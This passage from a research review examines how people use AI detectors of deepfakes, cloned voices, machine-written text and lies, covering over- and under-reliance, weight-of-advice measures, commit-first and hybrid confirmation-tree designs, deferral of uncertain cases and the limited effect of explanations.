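Some participants first did an exercise designed to make them angry, the closest any of these experiments came to testing judgment under emotional strain. They wrongly doubted genuine clips 5.2 points more often than other participants. After they saw the model's prediction, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that a detector might help correct suspicion caused by anger, but the evidence is weak and may not apply to people who are afraid.

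#### What aided viewers left unused

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, reanalysed the same answers to find out which visual clues viewers had failed to use. Groh's team had labelled each clip for seven features, including blur, darkness and a flickering face. Guo and colleagues imagined an ideal judge who sees a viewer's answer and knows how answers and features relate to the truth across all the clips. If this judge does better after learning that a face flickers, the viewer's answer must have left out something that the flicker could reveal. In symbols,

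unused value of a feature = R(answer and feature) − R(answer alone),

where R is the ideal judge's expected score. The score for each clip is 1 minus the squared gap between the judge's estimate and the truth (1 for fake, 0 for genuine). Some features are informative only in combination, so Guo and colleagues averaged each feature's contribution over all possible combinations.

A flickering face was the cue that unaided viewers underused most and the model underused least. Viewers used it more after seeing the model's prediction, but still much less than the model did. They can't simply have overlooked it, because they were 24.2 points more accurate on clips with a flickering face. They more likely noticed something odd but gave it too little weight. The prediction was only a percentage, so it wouldn't have told them that the flicker was a good reason to change their minds.

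Of the seven features, the model used whether a clip showed someone with dark skin the least, while viewers used it the second most. Seeing the model's prediction did not noticeably change how much viewers used this feature. "Used" here means only that their answers reflected what the feature could reveal, so they may not have treated skin colour as a sign of fakery. Only 12 of the 50 clips showed someone with dark skin, so the pattern might not hold in a larger set.

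Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations might help people use clues like the flicker better. The short explanations in Mittal's experiment did not help, but they described general faults in a recording and did not point to the moment where something sounded wrong.

### Why a pair can beat the person and lose to the machine

The table shows these results alongside the earlier fake hotel review example, where the task was to spot deception, not necessarily AI authorship.

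| Material | Person alone | Detector alone | Person with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, Gehrmann and colleagues | 54.2% | No verdict | 72.3% |
| Speech, Mittal and colleagues | 72.6% | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| Video, Groh and colleagues | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Wherever the detector was also scored alone, the accuracy of people who saw its verdict fell between that of unaided people and that of the detector. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found that this pattern is common. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

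On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The hotel reviews showed the same pattern.

The outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54), but outperformed both when the person was better (g = 0.46). Results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the averages are a poor guide to how well people will do with any particular detector.

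The counts from Mittal's experiment show why people find it hard to improve on a strong detector. An aided person beats her own unaided score if she accepts more good corrections than bad ones. To beat the detector, she has to keep her own answer more often when she is right than when she is wrong. In symbols, if she changes her mind only when the detector disagrees with her,

gain over the person alone = (mistakes corrected − right answers spoiled) / all answers

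gain over the detector alone = (right answers kept − mistakes kept) / all answers

Here "kept" refers only to answers the detector disagreed with. The better the detector is, the more of those answers are mistakes. In the voice experiment, the detector was right in 70% of disagreements. To be more accurate than the detector, listeners would have had to keep their correct answers about 2.4 times as often as their wrong ones. They kept 70% of their correct answers and 55% of their wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.3, so they had some sense of when to trust themselves, but not enough to outperform the detector.

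Someone who overruled the detector at random would score between their own accuracy and the detector's. To beat both, they need to know when to overrule it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing this, which would explain why combinations did well when the person was more accurate than the AI. It would also help explain why combinations have trouble with synthetic speech and text, since most people are bad at detecting these and their confidence is often only weakly related to whether they are right.

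Practice with feedback might improve this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that participants got the right answers as they went along in only ten of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical study lasted one session, with about 30 trials and no practice. Results tended to be better with feedback, though the evidence for a difference was weak. The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its advice. Without feedback, these human–AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48).

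That could explain why explanations made no difference on average in the original meta-analysis. An explanation may be of little use until people have learned which kinds tend to be good. But none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the better results may have come from something else about those experiments.

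## Do people trust detectors too much or too little?

People trust detectors both too much and too little, sometimes in the same experiment. In Mittal's experiment, listeners rejected many of the voice detector's correct verdicts and accepted some of its wrong ones. Psychologists call reluctance to take a program's advice "algorithm aversion" and a preference for it "algorithm appreciation". Jones and colleagues note in their review that experiments have found both. Which way people err seems to depend on the detector's reputation, the consequences of accusing someone, whether people find out when the detector is wrong, and how much they trust their own judgment.

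### How researchers measure reliance

When an adviser gives a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a reader estimates that a person wrote 40% of an article, sees a detector's estimate of 80% and settles on 60%. The weight is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5, because she moved halfway to the detector's estimate. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it.

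The weight alone doesn't show whether she relied on the detector too much. If a person really wrote 80% of the article, she should have moved further. If the true figure was 30%, following the advice increased her error from 10 points to 30.

Over many articles, the best weight depends on how accurate she and the detector are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, her average squared error is smallest when

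weight = V(reader) / [V(reader) + V(detector)],

where V is the average squared error of each one's estimates. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the detector's errors are typically half the size of hers, it is 0.8. A weight of 0.6 would therefore be too high for the first detector and too low for the second.

The ratio can take extreme values when the advice is close to the initial answer. For example, a reader who moves from 40 to 50 after seeing advice of 42 has a weight of 5. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, left out such cases and kept the ratio between 0 and 1. By this calculation, people gave a personal AI a weight of 0.41, while a different method of estimating its influence gave 0.55. Differences of that size between studies may therefore come from the method.

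For yes-or-no verdicts, researchers can measure how often people follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A higher score doesn't always mean better judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), giving people more detail about an AI's advice raised the score from 61.8% to 66.9% of decisions, but people were no better at telling good advice from bad. The score rose because they followed the AI more often. The AI was right on 75% of trials, so following it every time would have scored 75%.

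### ChatGPT as an adviser on machine-written news

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, measured the weight of advice in a task much like the example above. They gave 87 students at the University of Osaka 30 short Japanese news articles. People wrote a third of the articles, GPT-2 wrote another third, and the rest began with human text that GPT-2 continued. Students estimated how much of each article a person had written, saw an estimate from ChatGPT or another student, and could then revise their own. Accurate estimates earned more money, but students got no feedback until the end.

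A 2026 revision of the paper adds sessions with 133 more students, some of whom received advice from linguists. In the table, an accuracy of 0.72 means estimates were off by 28 points on average. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.60.

| Adviser | Accuracy of advice | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023–24 | 0.721 | 0.592 |
| Other students, 2023–24 | 0.719 | 0.326 |
| Earlier students, 2025 | 0.716 | 0.322 |
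| Linguists, 2025 | 0.692 | 0.551 |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | 0.722 | 0.505 |

Students' own first estimates scored about 0.70, close to each adviser's score. By the formula above, the best weight for each adviser would have been roughly 0.5 if the errors were independent. Students gave ChatGPT about that weight or slightly more, and gave one another far less. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from students undervaluing one another rather than overvaluing ChatGPT.

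A good reputation can lead people to give more weight to less accurate advice. The linguists' advice was the least accurate in the table, perhaps because they earned nothing extra for being right, but students gave it more weight than ChatGPT's advice that year. Students also relied more on advice when they believed its source was better at the task. Students who often used ChatGPT in daily life did not rely on it more.

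ChatGPT's advice raised students' accuracy from 0.703 to 0.734, while advice from other students raised it from 0.713 to 0.727. Fu and Hanaki attribute ChatGPT's advantage to better advice, but its advice was hardly more accurate than the other students' (0.721 versus 0.719). Students may have gained more from ChatGPT mainly because they gave its advice more weight. When two estimates are about equally good, averaging them cancels some of the errors. That would also explain why students with ChatGPT's advice were slightly more accurate than ChatGPT itself, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues found that people helped by an AI that is clearly better than they are usually do worse than the AI alone.

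Relying heavily on advice helped students only when the advice was good. When they gave it little weight, its quality hardly affected whether they improved. Poor advice from ChatGPT was less likely to help than poor advice from a student, presumably because students gave ChatGPT's advice more weight.

ChatGPT estimated how "real" each article was from a prompt that didn't mention AI, so its answers may partly reflect whether the news sounded true, not just whether AI wrote it.

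#### Paying for a second opinion

In their later experiment, Fu and Hanaki asked 158 students to bid for help with a similar task. Depending on their group, students could buy access to a GPT-4o chatbot set up as a detector, or a chat with another student. The computer drew a random price each round, and students who had bid at least that much normally got the help at that price. Students therefore had no reason to bid less than they thought the help was worth.

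Students first bid an average of 202 and 207 yen for the chatbot, depending on which model had written the articles, and 87 and 110 yen for a chat with another student. After 11 rounds, they saw how accurate they had been with and without help, and bid again. Average bids rose to 213 and 244 yen for the chatbot and fell to 76 and 92 yen for another student. These changes were not statistically significant, but students offered the chatbot were more likely to raise their bids than those offered a chat with another student.

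Students bid more for the chatbot, but their final accuracy was no better in rounds with either kind of help than when they reread the article alone. By one measure, they improved less with help. They took some notice of the feedback, since those who had gained more with help than without it were more likely to raise their bids, but they still preferred the chatbot.

Fu and Hanaki call this over-reliance on AI, but a bid measures only how much a student wants the advice. Someone can pay for a second opinion and then ignore it. The experiment is better evidence that students overvalued the chatbot than that they made mistakes by following it.

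### When a verdict accuses someone

People can also waste much of the benefit of an accurate program. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge statements about surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines. Each person read ten statements, half of them lies. Beside each statement was a verdict from a lie-detection model that the researchers had invented, on a scale from certain lie to certain truth. People answered on the same scale. The researchers told some participants that the model was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate, and made its verdicts correct at about those rates.

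The strong model had an AUC of 0.90, but the people who saw its verdicts reached only 0.76. (AUC is not the percentage of correct answers.) The weak model scored 0.54 and its users 0.57, a difference that is not statistically significant. People must have reversed some of the strong model's verdicts, not just softened them, because otherwise the AUC could not have fallen below about 0.79.

Nobody judged the statements without a model's verdict, so the experiment didn't measure how much the verdicts helped. People usually do little better than chance at spotting lies, so the strong model probably helped a good deal, though participants would have done better by copying its verdicts.

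People disagreed with the models mostly when the verdict was "lie". On a 100-point scale, people's answers were on average 17 points more trusting than the strong model's when its verdict was "lie", but only 3 points less trusting when its verdict was "truth". With the weak model, the differences were 22 and 8 points.

The claim that people reject *confident* accusations is harder to assess, because answers can fall further from an extreme verdict. Someone who ignored the model and always answered in the middle would be about 5 points from a hesitant verdict and 45 from a very confident one. This effect is the same for both kinds of verdict, but disagreement grew with the model's confidence only when the verdict was "lie", so people do seem to have resisted accusations in particular.

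Loconte and colleagues offer several explanations. People tend to assume that others are honest, and falsely calling someone a liar has a social cost. Participants also overrated themselves. Even those who had read that the model was 89% accurate rated their own judgment slightly above it on average, and those who thought they could beat the model disagreed with it more. The experiment didn't test the social cost directly, because a "lie" verdict had no consequences for anyone and participants earned nothing extra for being right.

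#### Why lies are different from synthetic text

A lie detector tests whether someone is sincere, while a provenance detector tests how a message was made. People wrote all the statements in this experiment, so a perfect provenance detector would have labeled every one of them as human-written, including the lies.

Calling a statement a lie always accuses its author. Calling a text synthetic may accuse a student who handed in an essay, but it accuses nobody in particular if the text is an anonymous product review. Reluctance to accuse is therefore likely to matter more in a classroom or on a phone call with a relative than in a social media feed. People may also be less inclined to assume that a message is human than that it is honest. In the debates described earlier, about half the people who had faced a human thought their opponent was an AI.

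### Telling people how often a detector is wrong

*Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested how people use information about a detector's errors. The study asked 400 people, 390 of whom gave usable answers, to judge whether pictures of faces were real or synthetic. Each person saw verdicts from two supposed detectors, one described as having a 3% false positive rate and the other 30%. Both were actually right on exactly half the pictures. Some participants had first read two examples of harm from deepfakes, such as fake kidnappings.

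The last column of the table is calculated from the other results. It shows how much more often people answered "real" after a "real" verdict than after a "synthetic" one.

| Examples of harm | Claimed false positive rate | "Synthetic" verdicts followed | "Real" verdicts followed | Influence of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 3% | 59% | 67% | 26 points |
| No | 30% | 53% | 74% | 27 points |
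| Yes | 3% | 57% | 70% | 27 points |
| Yes | 30% | 63% | 72% | 35 points |

People who had not read the examples were less willing to believe a "synthetic" verdict from the detector with the higher claimed false positive rate, and more willing to believe a "real" one. This makes sense, because a detector that flags pictures too readily should miss fewer fakes. But the verdicts moved people's answers by almost the same amount for both detectors. The higher claimed rate made people lean further towards "real" without making them depend less on the detector.

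The examples of harm changed the pattern. People who had read them followed more of the "synthetic" verdicts from the detector with the 30% rate than from the one with the 3% rate. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a sense of danger made people prefer false alarms to missed fakes. That is plausible, but people who had read the examples did not report feeling more at risk at the end (4.78 on a seven-point scale, versus 4.90 for everyone else), so something else about the examples may have caused the difference.

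The detectors were no more accurate than chance, and people's average trust in both was below the midpoint of the scale, but the verdicts still swayed their answers. How much people said they trusted a detector did not reliably predict whether their answers would follow its verdicts.

### What happens when the help is taken away

A person who uses a good detector for long enough might learn to manage without it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, looked for such learning over four weeks. In each of three sessions, 67 people judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without the chatbot. AI had generated the fake items, so the task combined detecting AI-generated content with judging whether news was true.

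The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o and could search the web, presented evidence and argued for the correct answer. People's accuracy was 21 points higher after the discussions than before. When they began with a wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations, whereas Mittal's listeners corrected fewer than half of their mistakes after seeing a bare verdict or a short reason. A conversation may be more persuasive. But Rani and colleagues had already removed the items that the chatbot misjudged, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether people would have believed the chatbot when it was wrong.

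The benefit did not carry over to new items. When people judged items alone, right after talking to the chatbot, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline was on fake items.

Another result suggests that this apparent loss of skill may be temporary. At the start of each session, before anyone had talked to the chatbot, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could easily be chance. People may have grown used to letting the chatbot check things for them, or they may have been tired by the end of each session. Nobody completed the sessions without the chatbot, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. But it gives no sign that three sessions of accurate help taught people to spot fakes on their own.

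Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as initially sceptical but increasingly convinced that the chatbot was teaching them. If they overestimate what they have learned, they may later reject a detector's correct verdict.

The style of the conversation may matter. People did somewhat better alone after conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions, though the questions did not seem to help while people were using the chatbot. Rani and colleagues tested many correlations, so this one needs to be confirmed by an experiment.

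### What pushes people each way

#### Reputation

People rely more on an adviser with a strong reputation, whether or not the adviser deserves it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) asked people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. Participants gave the AI's estimate about 0.07 more weight for every 20 points of accuracy they attributed to it. But people seem to adjust too little for real differences in quality. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes earlier research in which the weight people gave an algorithm's forecast depended only weakly on how informative it was compared with their own. People are therefore likely to rely too much on a poor detector that is well known, and they may ignore an excellent one they have never heard of.

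#### The cost of accusing someone

People hesitate to act on a flag because accusations have consequences, but a detector can also make accusing easier. Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people were less willing to accuse others of lying without an algorithm's support. People who chose to see the algorithm's verdict were more likely to follow its accusations than those who were shown it automatically. By analogy, someone who pastes a suspicious message into a detector may be more likely to believe a flag than a moderator whose software shows flags automatically.

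#### Feedback

Feedback can lead people to rely on a detector too much or too little, because they may conclude too much from a few cases. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), one of 22 participants stopped using an automatic fact-checker for the rest of the session after a single wrong verdict. Even a detector that is right 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in its first ten verdicts. A poor detector could also happen to get its first few verdicts right, leading people to trust it too much.

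Outside an experiment, people will also discover a detector's false alarms more often than its misses. A student will probably complain if a detector flags an essay they wrote themselves, but a reader may never find out that a review the detector labeled "human" was synthetic. People who judge a detector mainly by complaints would therefore come to trust its "human" verdicts more than they should.

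Viewers in *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) did better when they reassessed deepfakes after being told the right answer for each item, but they still repeated many errors and made some new ones.

#### Confidence in one's own judgment

Confident people give advice less weight. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, every 20 points of confidence in one's own estimate was associated with about 0.06 less weight on the AI's. This is reasonable if confident people are more often right. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people tend to be overconfident when judging deepfakes, though some studies find a modest link between confidence and accuracy. With cloned voices, Ivory's listeners were no more accurate when they felt sure. If such listeners overrule a good detector whenever they feel certain, they will mostly replace correct verdicts with wrong ones.

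## How should human and detector judgments be combined?

If a detector is much more accurate than the people who use it, letting it decide alone is usually most accurate. But a detector's accuracy can fall sharply on unfamiliar material, and some organisations want a person to approve every decision. Researchers have studied four ways of combining human and detector judgments. The most common is advice, where a person sees the detector's verdict and then decides. In a commit-first design, the person answers before seeing the verdict and can then change the answer. In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and the detector judge independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. In a deferral system, the detector decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to people.

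Most of the evidence comes from medical images, reviews and video. All of it concerns how accurately people judge, not whether they resist persuasion.

### Answering before seeing the verdict

Asking people to make their own judgment before seeing an AI's advice is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", design features meant to make people reason before they accept the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such features reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. The features were most helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, but people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with help from a supposed AI. Wrong advice swayed them more when they saw it before making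 their own judgment.

Committing to an answer first also makes people reject good advice. The radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022) agreed with the AI less often if they had recorded a provisional answer, whether or not the AI was right. They also found its advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording an answer first did not slow them down. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes earlier research in which experts who answered first made less use of an AI that was more accurate than they were.

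So a commit-first design suits a poor detector better than a good one. In the voice and video experiments described earlier, which both used this design, people kept many wrong answers that the software could have corrected.

### Letting a second person break the tie

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the confirmation tree with advice, using 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people from ten existing datasets. One dataset contains the deepfake videos from Groh's experiment. Another contains genuine and deceptive hotel reviews, from a different experiment than the one mentioned earlier. Paid writers wrote the deceptive ones, so that task tests whether people can spot deception, not AI authorship. A third asks whether news headlines are true. The other seven cover skin cancer (two), colonoscopy (two), the sentiment of beer and book reviews, and predictions of whether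 offenders would be rearrested. None involves recognising synthetic speech or text.

Berger and colleagues simulated the confirmation tree rather than having people use it. They combined the AI's answer to each case with the unaided answers of every possible pair of people, and compared the results with the answers of people who had seen the AI's advice. In at least three datasets, including the deepfakes, those people had answered once before seeing the advice, so the comparison also covers some designs in which people commit to an answer first.

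The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The gain was 4.6 points for deepfakes, 6.7 for deceptive reviews, 3.0 for headlines (where the interval included zero), and 0.3 for beer reviews.

The two methods differ only when the first person and the AI disagree, which happened in about a third of cases. The table shows how often each method was right in those cases.

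| Disagreement | Share of all cases | Advised person ends up right | Second person is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received the AI's advice mostly kept their own answers. This helped when the AI was wrong, but more often the AI was right and keeping their answers hurt them. The second person has no earlier answer to defend.

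The tree does better than advised people mainly because it sides with the AI more often, and the AI was right in 77% of cases. There is little evidence that tiebreakers are better at telling good AI answers from bad ones. If we treat siding with a correct AI as a hit and siding with a wrong one as a false alarm, d′ is about 0.43 for advised people and 0.48 for tiebreakers. The criterion differs much more, at about +0.63 for advised people and −0.31 for tiebreakers. Out of 100 cases, the tree gets about 21 of the 34 disagreements right, compared with 17 or 18 for advised people. Siding with the AI every time would also get 21 right.

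For the same reason, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than advised people on cases the AI got wrong, and 10.4 points more accurate on cases the AI got right. If those two figures held for other detectors, the tree would be more accurate than advised people whenever the detector was right more than about 53% of the time.

#### What the second person costs

The tree requires more human work than giving a person the detector's advice. Berger and colleagues report that a second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, though their supplementary figures put the lowest rate at 20%, for expert endoscopists. The rate was 42% for deepfakes and 49% for deceptive reviews. The study does not compare the tree with other ways an organisation could use that time, such as giving two people the detector's advice.

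The second person's skill matters a lot. Berger and colleagues sorted people into low, middle and high performers in the five datasets where the same people judged with and without advice. When a high performer broke ties, the tree beat advice by 17 points for low performers and 5.6 points for high performers, but it did slightly worse than advice for everyone when a low performer broke them. A team with one excellent listener should therefore probably reserve that person for breaking ties.

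The simulated tiebreakers also didn't know that anyone had disagreed. A real tiebreaker who knows how the detector and the first person each judged the item may defer to one of them, so the tree's results may depend on withholding those judgments from the second person.

### When does the tree beat the detector alone?

Suppose each person is right with probability h and the detector with probability a, and that their errors are independent. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways:

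- The first person and the detector are both right, with probability ha.
- The first person is right, the detector is wrong and the second person is right, with probability h²(1 − a).
- The first person is wrong, the detector is right and the second person is right, with probability h(1 − h)a.

Adding these gives

accuracy of the tree = ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a.

This equals h + h(1 − h)(2a − 1), so the tree is more accurate than one person working alone whenever the detector is right more than half the time.

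Beating the detector is harder. The tree overrules the detector only when both people disagree with it. That corrects a mistake with probability h²(1 − a) and spoils a right answer with probability (1 − h)²a. The tree is therefore more accurate than the detector only if

a < h² / [h² + (1 − h)²].

The right-hand side is the chance that two people who agree with each other are right. Overruling the detector is worthwhile only if that chance is higher than the detector's own chance of being right.

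In Müller and Choong's listening game, people were right 68.7% of the time. With listeners that accurate, a decision tree that combines their judgments with a detector's would beat the detector alone only if the detector were right less than about 83% of the time. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time. Combining it with these listeners would give a tree that is right about 88% of the time, much better than a listener alone but worse than the detector.

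The next table repeats the calculation for less accurate detectors. The calculation uses the average rates Berger and colleagues found, with listeners following opposing advice 34% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong.

| Detector alone | Listener with advice | Tree | Clips that need a second listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.5% | 78% | 88% | 33% |
| 83% | 75% | 83% | 38% |
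| 74% | 73% | 79% | 41% |
| 50% | 67% | 69% | 50% |

The limit depends heavily on how skilled the people are. People judge text correctly about 52% of the time on average, and at that accuracy the tree would outperform only a detector that was right less than 54% of the time. Russell and colleagues tested five experienced readers, who were right about 95% of the time. With them, the tree would outperform any detector that was right less than 99.7% of the time, if their errors were independent of the detector's.

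#### Rare fakes

Accuracy on balanced sets hides a problem with false alarms. Listeners in the 2026 game called 35.9% of real clips fake, so two of them will often agree on a false accusation. In the earlier example, where 2% of calls are synthetic and the detector has a 95% hit rate and a 5% false positive rate, about 28% of the detector's flags are correct. Adding two such listeners in a tree triples the false positive rate to about 15%, and only 11% of the tree's "synthetic" verdicts are correct. A simpler rule, which labels a call synthetic only if the detector and one listener both flag it, would raise that share to about 43% but catch only 68% of the fakes.

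Changing the detector's threshold also adjusts the balance. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that if the detector labels everything genuine, the tree labels an item fake only when both people do, whereas if the detector labels everything fake, one person calling the item fake is enough. Thresholds between these extremes give a range of compromises that an all-human panel can't match.

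### Shared mistakes and unfamiliar generators

The calculations above assume independent errors, which is optimistic. Two people may miss the same convincing clone, and a detector may miss it too. Berger's ten datasets suggest that cases the AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people as well. If errors were independent, the second person, who broke ties, would be right equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. Instead, these tiebreakers were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong.

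*The hybrid confirmation tree* extends the formula to shared errors by assuming that the second person and the detector each copy the first person's answer in a share of cases that depends on Cohen's κ. This measure of agreement is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected from their accuracy and 1 when they always agree. Suppose listeners are right 68.7% of the time and the detector 75%. With independent errors, the tree is right 79.5% of the time. If the two listeners have a κ of 0.3 with each other, that drops to 76.2%. If the first listener also has a κ of 0.2 with the detector, it drops to 75.2%, almost the same as the detector alone.

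Those values of κ are invented, but the problem is real. In the same paper's tests on six datasets, including 1,347 judgments of Groh's deepfakes, the tree was less accurate than the machine alone every time. But it beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points while using 28% to 44% less human work. An organisation that already relies on human panels would therefore gain from replacing one person with a good detector.

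It is unclear how often people and speech detectors make the same mistakes. Müller and colleagues concluded in 2021 that both struggle with similar types of fake. In the 2026 game, the overlap was only partial. Commercial voices were the hardest for people, but the detector scored above 90% on them. The detector did worst on systems that produce speech piece by piece (83.7%), which people also found hard, and on diffusion systems, which build speech by gradually removing noise (84.7%). Differences can be larger in other media. According to *Is this real?*, an algorithm beat people at spotting synthetic faces in still images, while people beat a different algorithm on deepfake videos.

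The case for involving people is stronger when the generator is unfamiliar, because that can lower the detector's accuracy more than theirs. In *ReplayFactor*, for instance, the detector's accuracy fell to about 74% when both the generator and the recording device were unfamiliar. The tree in the table beats the detector by five points at that level, but loses by almost seven when the detector is at 94.5%. Using the tree therefore raises overall accuracy only if more than about 57% of clips come from the unfamiliar conditions. This assumes that listeners remain 68.7% accurate on poor audio, which they may not.

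If the detector fails badly enough, even the tree does worse than a single listener. In the experiment by Mai and colleagues, detectors tested on speech unlike their training data had an AUC of 25%, compared with about 74% for individual listeners. These detectors tended to rate real clips as more suspicious than fakes. Averaging many listeners' answers to each clip raised the human figure to about 95%, close to the detectors' perfect score on familiar speech. For an important recording from an unknown source, relying on a group of people may be safer than relying on one person and a detector.

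### Passing on the uncertain cases

Using a tree requires someone to listen to every clip, which is impossible for a phone company or a large platform. A deferral system avoids most of that work. Müller and Choong suggest one for speech, in which people review the clips the detector is unsure about, but they did not test it.

Deferral improves accuracy only if people are better than the detector on the particular cases it passes on. For example, a detector might classify 945 of 1,000 clips correctly, but only 60 of the 100 it is least sure about. If it passes those 100 to listeners and they get 69 right, the total rises to 954. If the clips are unusually hard and listeners get only 55 right, it falls to 940. Passing on whole categories would be a mistake with the detector in the listening game, because it was more accurate than people even on the systems where it did worst.

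For human review of uncertain cases to work, the detector's errors must also have uncertain scores. GPTZero gave a few human-written passages the same near-certain scores as AI text, so a review queue based on uncertainty would not have included them. A voice from a new generator could also go unreviewed if the detector scored it as almost certainly genuine.

#### Choosing what to review

Some systems average the scores of several detectors, which offers two possible signs of trouble. The average may be close to 50%, or the detectors may disagree with one another. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, compared the two in a simulation with 3 to 50 detectors. They measured the uncertainty of the average by its entropy, which is highest at 50% and splits into two parts:

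entropy of the average = average uncertainty within each detector + disagreement between detectors.

If five detectors all give a clip a 50% chance of being fake, their combined score is no better than a guess, but they don't disagree at all. A queue ordered by disagreement would put that clip last. It would also move up clips on which the detectors disagree, even when their average score is fairly confident and usually right.

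In a simulation by Bernardino and Aparicio, when only 10% of cases could be reviewed, a queue ordered by disagreement between detectors caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the system's errors than one ordered by entropy. Adding detectors widened the gap, from 13 points with three detectors to 57 with fifty in the setting most favourable to disagreement. The more elaborate scores they tried improved on entropy by at most 3.7 points. The simulation used idealised scores and no human reviewers, so it shows which errors would reach a person but not how many that person would correct.

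#### What the reviewer should see

Reviewers may judge more accurately when they don't see the detector's prediction. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested this with images that a model had deferred to people. Telling people about the deferral helped them, but showing them the model's uncertain prediction could make them less accurate, especially when it was wrong. This fits the argument for keeping judgments independent in the confirmation tree. A moderator could see that the detector had low confidence without seeing its prediction.

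### Do explanations help?

An explanation might help people tell when a detector is wrong, which neither advice nor the tree does well. In four of Berger's datasets, the AI gave reasons or other extra information in some conditions. These 16 conditions included another 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. The tree was more accurate than the people in 11 conditions, about equal in two and less accurate in three.

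The tree's three losses all came from the deceptive hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone were right 51% of the time, so a human tiebreaker was nearly guessing and couldn't contribute much. Advice beat the tree by the most, 6.0 points, when people saw the AI's verdict and a statement of its accuracy, with no explanation. A verdict with a heatmap of influential words beat the tree by 4.1 points. A verdict with example reviews was ahead by only 1.2 points, which could be chance, and a verdict with a random heatmap did about as well as the tree. People who saw highlights, heatmaps or examples but no verdict did roughly 11 to 14 points worse than the tree.

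In this task, learning that the AI was much better than they were seems to have helped people more than its reasons did. The same information would be harmful if the stated accuracy came from tests on familiar material and the detector was now being used on output from a new generator.

Other experiments that measured decisions are also discouraging. The short reasons in Mittal's voice experiment made no difference. Adding explanations to the AI's advice did not improve dermatologists' diagnoses. The more detailed advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* mainly made people agree with the AI more often. Studies of news are more mixed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites research in which explanations helped laypeople spot untrustworthy articles as accurately as journalists, and other research in which explanations written by language models increased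 overreliance.

#### Explainable detectors for text and speech

Developers of explainable detectors have mostly measured the quality of the explanations, not the decisions people make with them. The text detector by Creo and Ranganath, described earlier, is one example. With false positives held to 1%, it caught 63.8% of AI texts, so readers would still often see a plausible explanation for a wrong verdict. The developers suggest that people could learn to recognise AI text from its explanations, but they have not tested this.

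*NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a text detector that lists the features pushing its score towards "AI" or "human", such as word length or how predictable each sentence is. A language model then turns the list into a short explanation. Two other language models judged 94.5% and 98.6% of these explanations faithful to the detector's evidence. However, one of these judges belongs to the same model family as the model that wrote the explanations, and the two judges agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. Even a faithful explanation could make a detector's mistake more convincing, and this detector wrongly flagged 71 of 1,340 human texts (5.3%).

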